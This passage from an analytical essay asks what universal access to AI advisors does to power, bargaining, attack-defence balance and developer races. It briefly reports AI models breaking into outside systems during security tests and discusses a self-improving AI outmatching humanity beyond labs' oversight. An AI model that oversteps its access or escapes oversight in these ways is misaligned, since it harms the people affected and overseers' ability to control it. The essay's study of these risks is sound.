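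Sharp and colleagues discuss a more modest aim, "universal basic agency", in which everyone would be entitled to a useful agent, even if some people had better agents or more of them. This could help a lot with tasks like filling in forms and claiming benefits, which are a particular burden for people on low incomes. It would help little in a price war or an election, where success depends on having better agents than the other side, or more of them. Poorer users would also have fewer alternatives if the service failed or got worse, and a government that relied on one supplier could find it hard to switch.

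Their paper is a framework for studying these differences and does not estimate how large they are. The authors say researchers still need, among other things, good measurements of who uses agents and how much a better agent helps its user.

### Power that comes from being needed

The contest model treats strength as something people bring to the contest. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that most people have power mainly because others need their work. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Companies offer good pay and perks to keep their staff. People who are needed can make demands, and sometimes get their way even when the other side loses a lot by agreeing.

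Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces human labour to remove this source of power. An advisor could tell a redundant worker exactly how to negotiate, but the employer would have no reason to negotiate. In the model, the worker's strength has fallen towards zero, so multiplying it by ten still leaves it near zero.

Drago and Laine compare the danger to the "resource curse", in which a government that gets its money from oil or minerals has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies could be in the same position. They suggest watching where state revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

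Rulers who don't need their people's work sometimes look after them anyway. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how rulers judge threats to their survival. If they are right, an AI advisor might give citizens some power by helping them organise, although it would also help the ruler stop them.

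Norway avoided the resource curse in another way. It was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This suggests that institutions can protect people whose work the state doesn't depend on, at least if the institutions are in place before the money arrives.

Drago and Laine also argue that AI will make money more powerful. At present, rich people and companies often struggle to buy talent because it is rare and hard to recognise, and the most talented people often care about things other than money. AI talent has none of these drawbacks, and anyone who can pay for the computing can have as many copies as they like. An investment fund might skip human founders and launch hundreds of companies run by AI.

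Equal advice can make people less equal by removing an advantage in skill that made up for a lack of money. Suppose strength is money multiplied by skill. A start-up with 1 unit of money and 100 of skill is then an even match for an established firm with 100 units of money and 1 of skill. If both get an advisor that surpasses every human expert, their skill becomes equal and the established firm wins 99.0% of the time. Equal advice can also make people more equal, since a landlord who used to win by hiring a better lawyer would lose that advantage.

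A rich party could pay for even better AI, and how much further that would get it depends on what Drago and Laine call returns to intelligence. They think extra intelligence can be very valuable in races, such as financial trading or making a scientific discovery first. It helps less when success depends on a particular piece of information or a slow physical process. They know of no general argument that settles which kind of situation is more common.

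An AI that only gave advice would threaten fewer jobs than one that also did the work. Lawyers and consultants might lose theirs, but people would still have to drive the lorries and staff the hospitals, and they could still go on strike. The argument applies fully only once AI can act as well as advise, and a society where everyone had access to AI advice would still face that threat.

### The proposed remedy

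The remedy in *The Intelligence Curse* has three parts, which Drago and Laine call "avert", "diffuse" and "democratize". They want to avert catastrophes by strengthening society's defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to rewrite insecure software. They fear that a disaster would lead governments to put AI under the control of a few people.

They would start diffusing AI with tools that make human workers more productive instead of replacing them. They want to keep people needed for as long as possible, so that more of them can gain skills and a stake in the AI economy. They also want cheap AI that people can run themselves. At $20,000 a year, a system that did a skilled job would be cheap enough for a company to replace an employee with, but too expensive for most individuals.

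In the longer run everyone would have an agent aligned to them personally. The agent would use its owner's judgement and local knowledge to earn money for them, and the state would tax that money as the owner's income. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

Proposals to democratise institutions include campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures. If people's work lost its value, a public fund could own shares in highly automated companies and pay part of the returns to citizens.

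The personal agents are the least convincing part of the plan. Drago and Laine expect AI eventually to outdo even the most talented people. If an agent no longer needed its owner's judgement, the owner's income would depend on the law that assigned them the agent's earnings. Drago and Laine acknowledge that making people more productive isn't a permanent solution, and they rely increasingly on ownership and democratic institutions as AI improves. Giving people access to AI is therefore probably not the most important part of their remedy in the long run.

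### Helping many weak parties act together

The best opposing argument is that advice can help people combine the power they already have. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose AI agents learn that a factory wants to increase its emissions. The agents immediately form a coalition and name the price at which the residents would accept the increase. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

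Krier's argument builds on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who held that a polluting factory and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Bargaining is usually expensive and difficult, because the neighbours would have to find one another, agree on a demand, hire a lawyer and make sure the factory kept its word. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs. Krier thinks AI could reduce $10,000 of legal fees to pennies.

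Coordination can change the odds much more than individual advice does. If the factory has 10,000 units of strength and each resident has 1, a resident acting alone wins about 0.01% of the time. If all 10,000 residents act together, they are as strong as the factory and win half the time, even if the advice makes none of them stronger. Their chance of winning is still limited to their share of the total strength, so against a factory with a million units they would win only about 1% of the time.

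*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, also predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs, including those of bargaining. It notes that users weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort the agent saves them, so some may not hold out for the best deal. In Britain, Obadia (2026) sets out a public research programme based on the idea that agents could represent people faithfully and negotiate for them at low cost.

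Krier anticipates that a few residents might hold out for absurd sums. He proposes a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone would be paid at a common price, so he thinks inflating a figure would only risk losing the deal. A common price may not be quite enough to prevent inflated figures, because if every owner has to agree, the highest figure could set the price, and whoever entered it would gain by asking for a little more. Krier also suggests taxing people on the value they claim, so exaggerating would raise their tax bill.

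Lower transaction costs would help strong parties coordinate too. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above competitive levels without explicit agreement. They also warn that well-resourced groups could use many agents to flood public consultations. A reader of Krier's essay added that effort can be a useful signal. A politician who receives ten thousand handwritten letters can tell that people care, but may learn very little from ten thousand written by agents.

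Another reader objected on the Cosmos Institute's site that a world of contracts might still favour the rich, who would have better agents. Krier answers a similar worry in the essay, writing that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's and that he expects agents to become cheap in the same way. Until then, governments or charities could provide basic agents, as they provide public defenders, or give everyone computing credits.

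Krier concedes that even perfect bargaining would not make the outcome fair. A poor farmer might sell a rich factory the right to pollute for very little because he needs the money now. The outcome also depends on who has the right to begin with. If residents have a right to clean air, the factory must pay them, but if the factory has a right to pollute, they must pay the factory. Krier leaves these starting rights to existing law and democratic politics, and he wants some community decisions settled by equal votes instead of by willingness to pay.

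The coalition also needs agents that can reach one another and deal with the other side. Pattison and colleagues say online platforms use technical barriers, terms of service and lawsuits to keep agents out. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a preliminary ruling pointed towards a rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. Under such a rule, a company could block the agents its customers were using to organise against it. Pattison and colleagues propose a presumption that people may send an agent wherever they are entitled to go themselves. An advisor that only gave advice would avoid this obstacle, but people would have to do the organising themselves.

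Drago and Laine's argument implies a limit on what a coalition can achieve. A union gets its power from the threat to stop work, which has no force if nobody needs the work. The residents in Krier's example instead have a legal right that the factory must buy from them, and they could keep it even if they were all unemployed. But that right depends on the state's willingness to enforce it. Krier discusses this difficulty, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers cannot bind themselves to a bargain because nobody above them can enforce it. He hopes that public records and automated audits would give a government more to lose by breaking its word. The residents would still need votes, courts or some other hold over their rulers, which advice alone would not give them.

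## Theory: what open access to advice does for attackers and defenders

Even if equal access to AI advice made lawsuits fairer, it could still make the world more dangerous. When a customer sues a company, each side has one opponent and knows roughly what to prepare for. But someone who wants to harm the public can choose the target, the time and the method, and most of the victims will never have asked their AI advisors about that particular danger.

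### True information that does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous. A general idea can be hazardous too, because a well-prepared expert may be able to work out the details. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also be hazardous, because someone who wants to do harm has countless options, and pointing out the few that would work saves them a long search.

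This last kind of hazard matters most for a superhuman advisor. An advisor that could compare a thousand plans and pick the best would help an attacker even if every fact it used was public. That weakens the argument developers can make that an answer does no harm if the information was already on the internet. Refusals can also give information away. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea suggest that it is valuable, so an advisor that refused only the most dangerous questions would show attackers which ideas to pursue.

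Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because information brings such large benefits. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's claim that access to classified information is many insiders' main source of power. Access to restricted information could likewise become the main source of power for whoever decides what an AI advisor may tell the public.

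### Why the number of users matters

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Real ones require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Only nine states have them, and experts don't believe any other group has ever had one. Bostrom expects that if anyone could have built a bomb from common materials, many cities would have been destroyed, even though almost everybody would have been horrified by the idea of destroying one.

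Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society changes drastically. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting more than a decade. The danger arises because states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

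A sufficiently destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it isn't very easy to make. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If it is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years.

The more people have access to an advisor, the more likely it is that someone will use it to cause mass harm. Suppose a billion people use one, one in a million of them is willing to cause mass harm, and each of those thousand people has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. If refusals or better defences cut each person's chance to 0.01%, that falls to about 10%. If instead only a million people had the advisor and one of them was willing to do harm, the chance would be 0.1%,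 even without those protections.

Nobody knows the right numbers to put into this calculation. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do such a thing and could not be deterred, but this is a judgement rather than a count. These people exist with or without an AI advisor, so the added risk depends on how much the advisor improves their chances of success. If each had a 0.001% chance without it, the overall risk was already about 1%. Trials have measured how much AI helps people with parts of such tasks, but not whether they would succeed at the whole task.

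The calculation also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If a thousand people get the same plan from the same advisor, they may well all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the plan can work at all and, if it can, each person has a 1% chance of carrying it out. Each person's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success is 10% instead of 63%. However, the risk accumulates over time, so a 10% risk every year becomes about 65% over ten years.

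Vetting users might reduce the risk less than it does in the original example, where keeping half of the dangerous people away from the advisor lowers the chance of disaster from 63% to 39%. Bostrom expects halving the number of people with such motives to reduce the risk by perhaps 5% to 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. Devastating civilisation might take anywhere from one successful attacker to many thousands. Suppose the number needed is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on upwards. If 8,000 people are ready to attack and can all succeed, halving their number helps only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, which is about 8% of the cases in which 8,000 would have been enough.

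An advisor could also contribute to a disaster that nobody intends. Bostrom describes an action that saves each person a little money but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% of income might tempt that many people. If a billion people each asked an advisor for the best plan for themselves, they might find such actions more often than they do now.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He also worries that planning for extreme but very unlikely cases leads to bad policy. His point about data is a fair objection to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker against Bostrom's hypothesis, because a single invention could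 break with the trend without any warning in the data.

### How better tools on both sides change the balance

Defenders would have the advisor too, so an attacker's chance of success depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what a defender must spend to stop the attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that in ground invasions and attacks on software, increased investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

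A border wall shows why, since a wall along half of a border is almost useless because an army can go around it, but a complete wall has no gap. In 1940 Germany exploited the fact that France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, did not extend along the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe think cost was a significant reason for that gap, so France might have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

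Their software model works similarly. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, which an attacker and a defender look for separately. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has not found. If each finds 10, the defender will on average have found one of the attacker's 10, which leaves 9 usable flaws. In general, if the attacker finds A of the N flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D) / N usable flaws. The table gives this number for different levels of effort.

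| Flaws the defender finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | If the attacker finds half as many | If the attacker finds a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving both sides a better advisor is like moving down the table. Software could therefore become less secure for a while before it became much more secure. Defenders with more resources than attackers would be in less danger during this period, but they would still go through it, and an attacker may need only one usable flaw.

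Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than human searchers do, and this overlap favours the defender. Universal access might therefore help defenders, because if everybody used the same advisor, attackers would find fewer flaws that defenders had missed. The numbers above don't include this effect. But the model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers created them, and then get everyone to install the repairs.

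Extra investment eventually favours the defender if fully protecting a point stops any attack there, and if the defender can invest enough to protect every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the second condition holds for a warship under missile attack, because its interceptors would start to interfere with one another. More missiles on both sides would then help the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future research.

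A shift in advantage towards attackers can be costly even for states that stay at peace. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier than attack, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy spending and any war is large. If attackers have a big advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and cheaper. An AI advisor shared by every government could therefore do harm by moving the world from easy defence to a moderate attacker's advantage, though we can infer little from a two-state model about a world with many armed groups.

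### Why software is easier to defend than biology

Publishing dangerous knowledge can warn defenders as well as help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain what determines which effect is larger. Attackers gain most if they couldn't have discovered the information themselves but can use it. Defenders gain most if the information is new to them and there is a remedy that can reach everyone cheaply.

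Software flaws often meet the conditions that favour defenders. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. This is why security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

Biology is much less favourable to defenders. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Even when scientists can design a vaccine, somebody has to test it, manufacture it and give it to people one at a time. A superhuman advisor might design a vaccine in hours, but it could not speed up the rest nearly as much. Meanwhile, the pathogen would spread without further effort from the attacker.

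Knowledge about physical and social weaknesses can also be hard to turn into a defence. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems. Plans for enriching uranium help people make a bomb but don't help them build better shelters. Criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

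Some argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have discovered its contents themselves. A beginner can't follow the paper, and the best laboratories may not need it. A superhuman advisor would widen this zone in both directions, because it could explain each step to beginners and give the best laboratories ideas that no human had thought of. The same is true for defenders, so the advisor might help a small clinic with no security staff more than it would help a large bank.

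### The case against openness

Scott Alexander used a parable to illustrate the danger of sharing too much in a 2015 essay on Slate Star Codex. In 1920, a group of influential people fear that one country will monopolise nuclear weapons. They discover a bomb that anyone can make out of car parts, and they send instructions to every household so that no country can dominate the others. But a bomb built slightly wrong will blow up half the planet, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed. The weapon is so dangerous that ordinary carelessness can cause the disaster without anyone intending harm.

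Alexander also thought the monopoly OpenAI feared was a much smaller danger. He pointed out that the United States was once the only nuclear power and, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly failed to press its advantage. He expected governments to break up any company that became too powerful. He thought an AI that could defeat a government before the government could react would also be too dangerous to give to everyone.

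Alexander's argument depends on AI being hard to control and improving very suddenly. So far, progress has looked more like the slow case, where he granted that openness could work. Zuckerberg writes in Meta's essay that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months. But he also thinks a self-improving AI could get at least 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and progress might then become sudden. Alexander's assumption that AI is hard to control has held up better, since several companies' models have broken into outside systems during security tests.

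One reply to Alexander is that a careless person couldn't run such an AI even with the plans. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing. That would stop most individuals from running it at first, but not careless companies or governments, and the protection would weaken as computing became cheaper.

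In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom worried more about races between developers than about reckless individuals. If developers all share their code and discoveries, nobody gets far ahead. The leader may then lose its lead if it adopts any safety measure that takes time or makes its AI less capable. Bostrom accepted that openness might make it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits of AI, and he thought its short-term effects were mostly good. He favoured openness more when it concerned safety methods and goals. The risk of a race is hard to separate from the protection against monopoly, because both come from having competitors close behind the leader.

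Both objections are mainly about publishing how to build AI. A company that runs an advisor on its own computers can offer it to everyone while keeping the code and weights private, which avoids much of the problem. But users could still ask the advisor for harmful plans.

If attack is far cheaper than defence, concentrated power may be the lesser evil. Suppose AI makes it possible to build a cheap weapon that nothing can stop. A few governments might deter one another from using it, but deterrence would fail among millions of people, some of whom don't mind dying. The only protection would be to keep the weapon from spreading, which would take an authority strong enough to overrule everyone else. That authority could still let people use AI for medicine or business after removing the dangerous abilities. If AI also made it very cheap to give everyone a good life, this could happen even if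 only a few of the people in charge cared about the rest of the population.

The last step is the weakest, because rulers who can afford to look after their people don't always do so, as Equatorial Guinea's record on child mortality shows. The argument also moves too quickly from controlling a weapon to controlling AI, because an authority could stop people from getting help with pathogens without monopolizing legal or business advice.

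However, even a narrow ban would require a lot of power to enforce if the weapon were easy to make. Bostrom describes a society in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers intervene when software detects suspicious behaviour. He thinks such surveillance might be the only protection against some inventions, and that a state couldn't build it quickly after the danger became clear. He also warns that it could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. So if the worst fears about attack are correct, universal access could lead to the concentrated power it is supposed to prevent, and so could the measures needed to make it safe.

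### The case that defenders can stay ahead

Zuckerberg expects society to handle AI as it handles weapons, by making sure defenders have more of it than attackers. The police and the army would have more computing power than criminals, so they would get more intelligence from the same models. He also wants ordinary people to have strong cybersecurity tools, because a few experts cannot protect the huge number of small systems that need protection. In the long run, he expects AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. This would be the bottom row of the software table, where attackers have nothing left to exploit.

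More computing helps a defender less when it has to be spread over many targets. If defenders have a thousand times an attacker's computing but must check ten thousand systems, each system gets only a tenth of what the attacker can use on one. The defender's disadvantage is smaller when many organisations run the same program, because one fix can protect them all. In an epidemic, more computing helps mainly until someone has designed a treatment. After that, the delays are in trials, factories and clinics. Zuckerberg recognises part of this problem and wants regulators to approve new treatments faster.

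He expects the physical materials for biological and chemical weapons to be easier to control than the spread of knowledge. The history of nuclear weapons supports him, since the scarcity of materials has limited who can build a bomb far more than secrecy has. Bostrom agrees that such controls can work well, and suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order so that customers would not need their own machines. But controls fail if the materials are already widely available, and a superhuman advisor might find substitutes for the controlled ones.

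Zuckerberg admits there are few precedents for judging the biological risk. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious harm, perhaps because there is little money in it. But those attackers had no expert help, so we can't infer from that record what attackers would do with a superhuman advisor. He would change course if harmful examples began to appear. This is sensible for dangers that start small, but a pathogen could kill millions of people before anyone could learn from the first example.

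Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for speeding up defensive technology in particular. He calls this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive or decentralised. He favours vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, partly because they protect people without requiring a central authority to decide who is dangerous. The approach resembles what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

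Buterin's approach needs an affordable defence against every sufficiently serious threat, because an attacker can choose the one society is least prepared for. Defences that work against many threats make this easier. Clean air, for example, can reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including some that nobody has identified, while a vaccine usually works against only one. Bostrom doubts that developing defences first is enough for threats where attackers would still have the advantage once technology has fully matured.

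Buterin's approach also depends on having the defences in place before the public can get the most dangerous advice. Until then, someone would have to hold back part of what the advisor could do. The wait might be short for software, but refitting the ventilation in a country's schools and offices would take years.

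## Theory: competition for an advantage above the public level

Better defences might one day make it safe for everyone to have the same advisor, but some people would still pay for a better one. If a hundred people apply for one job and a superhuman advisor writes all their applications, ninety-nine of them still won't get it. An applicant who wants better odds needs something the others lack. Medical advice is different, because a correct diagnosis is worth just as much to a patient if her neighbours get one too. But wherever rewards depend on rank, an advisor that everyone has gives nobody an advantage, and people have as much reason to seek an advantage as they did before.

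### How much rivals spend to get ahead

The earlier model of the company and its customer treated each side's strength as fixed. Economists also study how much strength rivals choose to buy. In the standard model, which Corchón surveys in *The theory of contests*, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and neither winners nor losers get their money back.

Suppose two equal firms compete for a contract worth 100. Each spends 25, wins half the time and can expect a profit of 25. Neither can gain by changing its spending while the other still spends 25. If one firm spent 30, it would win 54.5% of the time, but its expected profit would fall to 24.5. If it spent 20, its expected profit would be 24.4.

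When n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n². Ten firms competing for a contract worth 100 therefore spend 9 each, or 90 together, and each can expect a profit of 1. As more firms join, their total spending approaches the value of the prize.

If all ten firms get the same free advisor, the contract is still worth 100 and each firm still has nine equal rivals. They will keep spending a total of 90 on whatever can set them apart, such as more inference compute, private data or a model that the public can't use. A small business with the free advisor and nothing to spend would almost never win.

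Spending also depends on how much an extra dollar improves the odds. In a more general version of the model, halving the effect of a given percentage increase in spending also halves total spending, so the ten firms would spend 45. If the public advisor were so good that paying for a better one hardly improved a plan, firms would spend little on competing above the public baseline.

### When access raises spending and when it lowers it

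Universal access can raise spending by bringing in rivals who had stayed out. Suppose a third firm would have to spend twice as much as either of the other two to achieve the same effect. In the model, it doesn't compete, and the other two spend a total of 50. If a shared advisor makes the third firm as efficient as the others, it joins them, and the three spend a total of about 67.

Access can have the same effect on two firms that are already competing. If one gets four times as much out of every dollar, each spends 16 and the stronger firm wins 80% of the time. The weaker firm doesn't think it worth spending more, so the stronger one doesn't need to. An advisor that made them equally effective would make the contest fairer but raise their total spending from 32 to 50.

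Access can also lower spending, because a private advantage is worth less if everyone else soon catches up. Suppose a better AI is worth 100 to its owner if the lead lasts a year. If public models catch up in three months, the lead is worth about 25, and ten rivals would spend 22.5 in total to get it. A smaller prize also attracts fewer rivals. If each firm could earn 1 by doing something else, a prize of 100 would attract ten firms, while a prize of 25 would attract five, which would spend 20 in total.

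The size of the prize usually affects total spending more than the number of rivals does. Two equal rivals together spend half the value of the prize, so adding more rivals can at most double the total. If universal access cuts the value of a lead by more than half, total spending falls no matter how many equal rivals join the original two.

But a short lead can be worth as much as a long one. A firm might use two months with a better AI to win a patent or sign up customers who never leave, and keep these gains after its rivals caught up. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model. Bostrom notes that an inventor can profit from a brief period of exclusive knowledge by trading on it before the news spreads. So competition for AI better than the public level is most likely to continue where a temporary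 lead can bring a lasting gain.

Some of this spending would benefit everyone, because companies that pay to build a better AI can improve the public baseline later. But when two litigants spend money to outargue each other, it may achieve very little for anyone else.

### Traders who all see the same prices

Financial firms already compete for tiny advantages even though they all see the same information. When the price of a contract tied to the S&P 500 share index changes in Chicago, related investments elsewhere are briefly mispriced. Many firms notice at once, but exchanges process orders one at a time, so the first order to arrive gets the profit. Firms therefore pay for microwave links between cities and for space next to the exchanges' computers. Even if they had identical technology, one firm would still come first.

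Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. They used nine weeks of messages from 2015 between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the failed orders that show who lost. Shares in each of the largest companies averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second and gained about £2 on average. The races made up about 22% of trading in these shares, and the researchers estimated that such races were worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

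Six firms won 82% of the races. The races cost investors the equivalent of a tax of about £5 on a £100,000 trade. But investors also benefited from the technology that made the races possible, because trading became much cheaper overall when computers replaced people on trading floors. Universal access to AI could similarly leave most people better off while a few firms collect the profits from being slightly ahead.

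The comparison fits contests that reward whoever is first, such as a patent race, better than it fits lawsuits, where finishing a brief a day early gains nothing. The trading race also depends on a rule that exchanges could change. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes collecting orders and processing them together, for example every tenth of a second, so that traders compete on price instead of speed. Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

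Other institutions could also make small advantages less valuable. For example, a charity could draw lots among all the grant applications that met its standard. Applicants would then have little reason to pay for an AI that was slightly better than the public one. This wouldn't work for wars or elections, where the contest has to produce a winner.

### When a race makes developers careless

AI developers can get ahead by spending more or by skipping safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016.

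Each team in the model has a level of skill, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if it doesn't, the result is a disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity", which ranges from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

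The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and the range of possible skill is twice the range of possible safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to fear from making its own AI unsafe. But more teams make the race safer when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only the less skilled teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are more teams.

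Knowing more about rivals can also make the race more dangerous. When every team knows the others' skill, the best team takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead, so it takes fewer when the second team is close behind.

Universal access could make this race either more or less dangerous. If the public advisor taught every developer how to build advanced AI, their skills would become more equal and the leader would have less room to be careful. When skill hardly matters in the model, the teams take no precautions. But access could also reduce enmity, because losing is less frightening if the winner will share its AI with everyone. With five teams that know one another's skill, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67% to 45%. A believable promise to share the winning AI might therefore make the race safer, even if sharing the research behind it made the race more dangerous.

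These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has one finish line, no regulator and no way for teams to agree on precautions. In reality, developers release one AI system after another, so a careless company might lose customers or cause a small accident that the others learn from.

The result about information also depends on the teams having no agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers companies that try to keep an agreement to move more slowly. The longer a company's internal progress stays hidden, the more it gains by breaking the agreement, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Knowing about rivals' progress then helps by making cheating less attractive. But companies in a race have reasons to hide their progress, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this secrecy makes it harder for the public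 to debate the risks.

A large lead may also be dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played companies that chose between safe and unsafe development, for ten rounds on average. The experiment linked unsafe choices to falling behind. If real developers behave the same way, a leader with a big advantage would have room to be careful, but the companies chasing it might take more risks. The game is weak evidence about real developers, because a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model has much more at stake than anonymous players do.

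### AI that improves AI

A public baseline can limit a leader's advantage only if it keeps catching up. Zuckerberg acknowledges in Meta's essay that AI able to improve itself might prevent this. With the hundredfold gain in efficiency that he thinks possible, one system could use a fraction of the world's computing power and still outmatch everyone else combined. At that efficiency, a lab with 1% of the world's computing power would roughly match everyone else combined, and a lab with 2% would have about twice their effective capacity.

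He also says labs would find it hard to hold back, because any lab that didn't let its AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself would fall behind the labs that did.

Part of his answer is that several labs might reach self-improvement at around the same time. Whether a gap of a few months counts as the same time depends on how fast the systems improve. If capability doubles every year, a lab that starts three months early is about 1.2 times as capable as the next. If it doubles every month, the first lab is eight times as capable.

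Even if several labs stayed equally capable, they would check one another, and the public would still have only what the labs chose to release. Zuckerberg himself doubts that people can rely on the benevolence of superintelligent systems they don't direct. Bostrom points out that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human-like species that once shared the planet.

Zuckerberg's answer also includes a plan to reserve most computing for people's own goals. But people could direct most of the computing and still have a minority of the intelligence. Suppose people direct 90% of the computing and a self-improving system uses the other 10%. If only that system gets a hundredfold improvement in intelligence per unit of computing, it has about 92% of the total intelligence. If the labs immediately give everyone the improvement, people direct 90% again. So his plan depends on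 how quickly labs share what their AI discovers, even though a lab that shares a discovery gives up its lead.

People would also use their share of the computing power for billions of separate purposes, such as planning meals and running shops. A system could put all of its computing power toward a single goal, so it might prevail even with much less than half of the total. Zuckerberg's remaining safeguard is for labs to watch the system's goals and coordinate if it shows signs of harmful behaviour. He doesn't say who could make a lab stop if it disagreed about the signs or didn't want to lose its lead.

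Bostrom describes a case where sharing research more widely would make one lab more likely to break away, although sharing could also help prevent this. Suppose building an AI requires five separate, unlikely discoveries. A group ten times as large as another is roughly ten times as likely to make each one, so it is about 100,000 times as likely to make all five. If everyone shares the first four, the larger group is only about ten times as likely to make the fifth. This gives small groups a much better chance, but whichever group makes the final discovery could leave everyone else behind if enough computing power is already available to use it at once.

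If computing is the main limit instead, sharing the research gives the advantage to whoever owns the most computing. Power over AI would then follow existing wealth and political power more closely. That might prevent a small lab from taking over, but it wouldn't make society more equal.

### Sharing the strongest capabilities among several institutions

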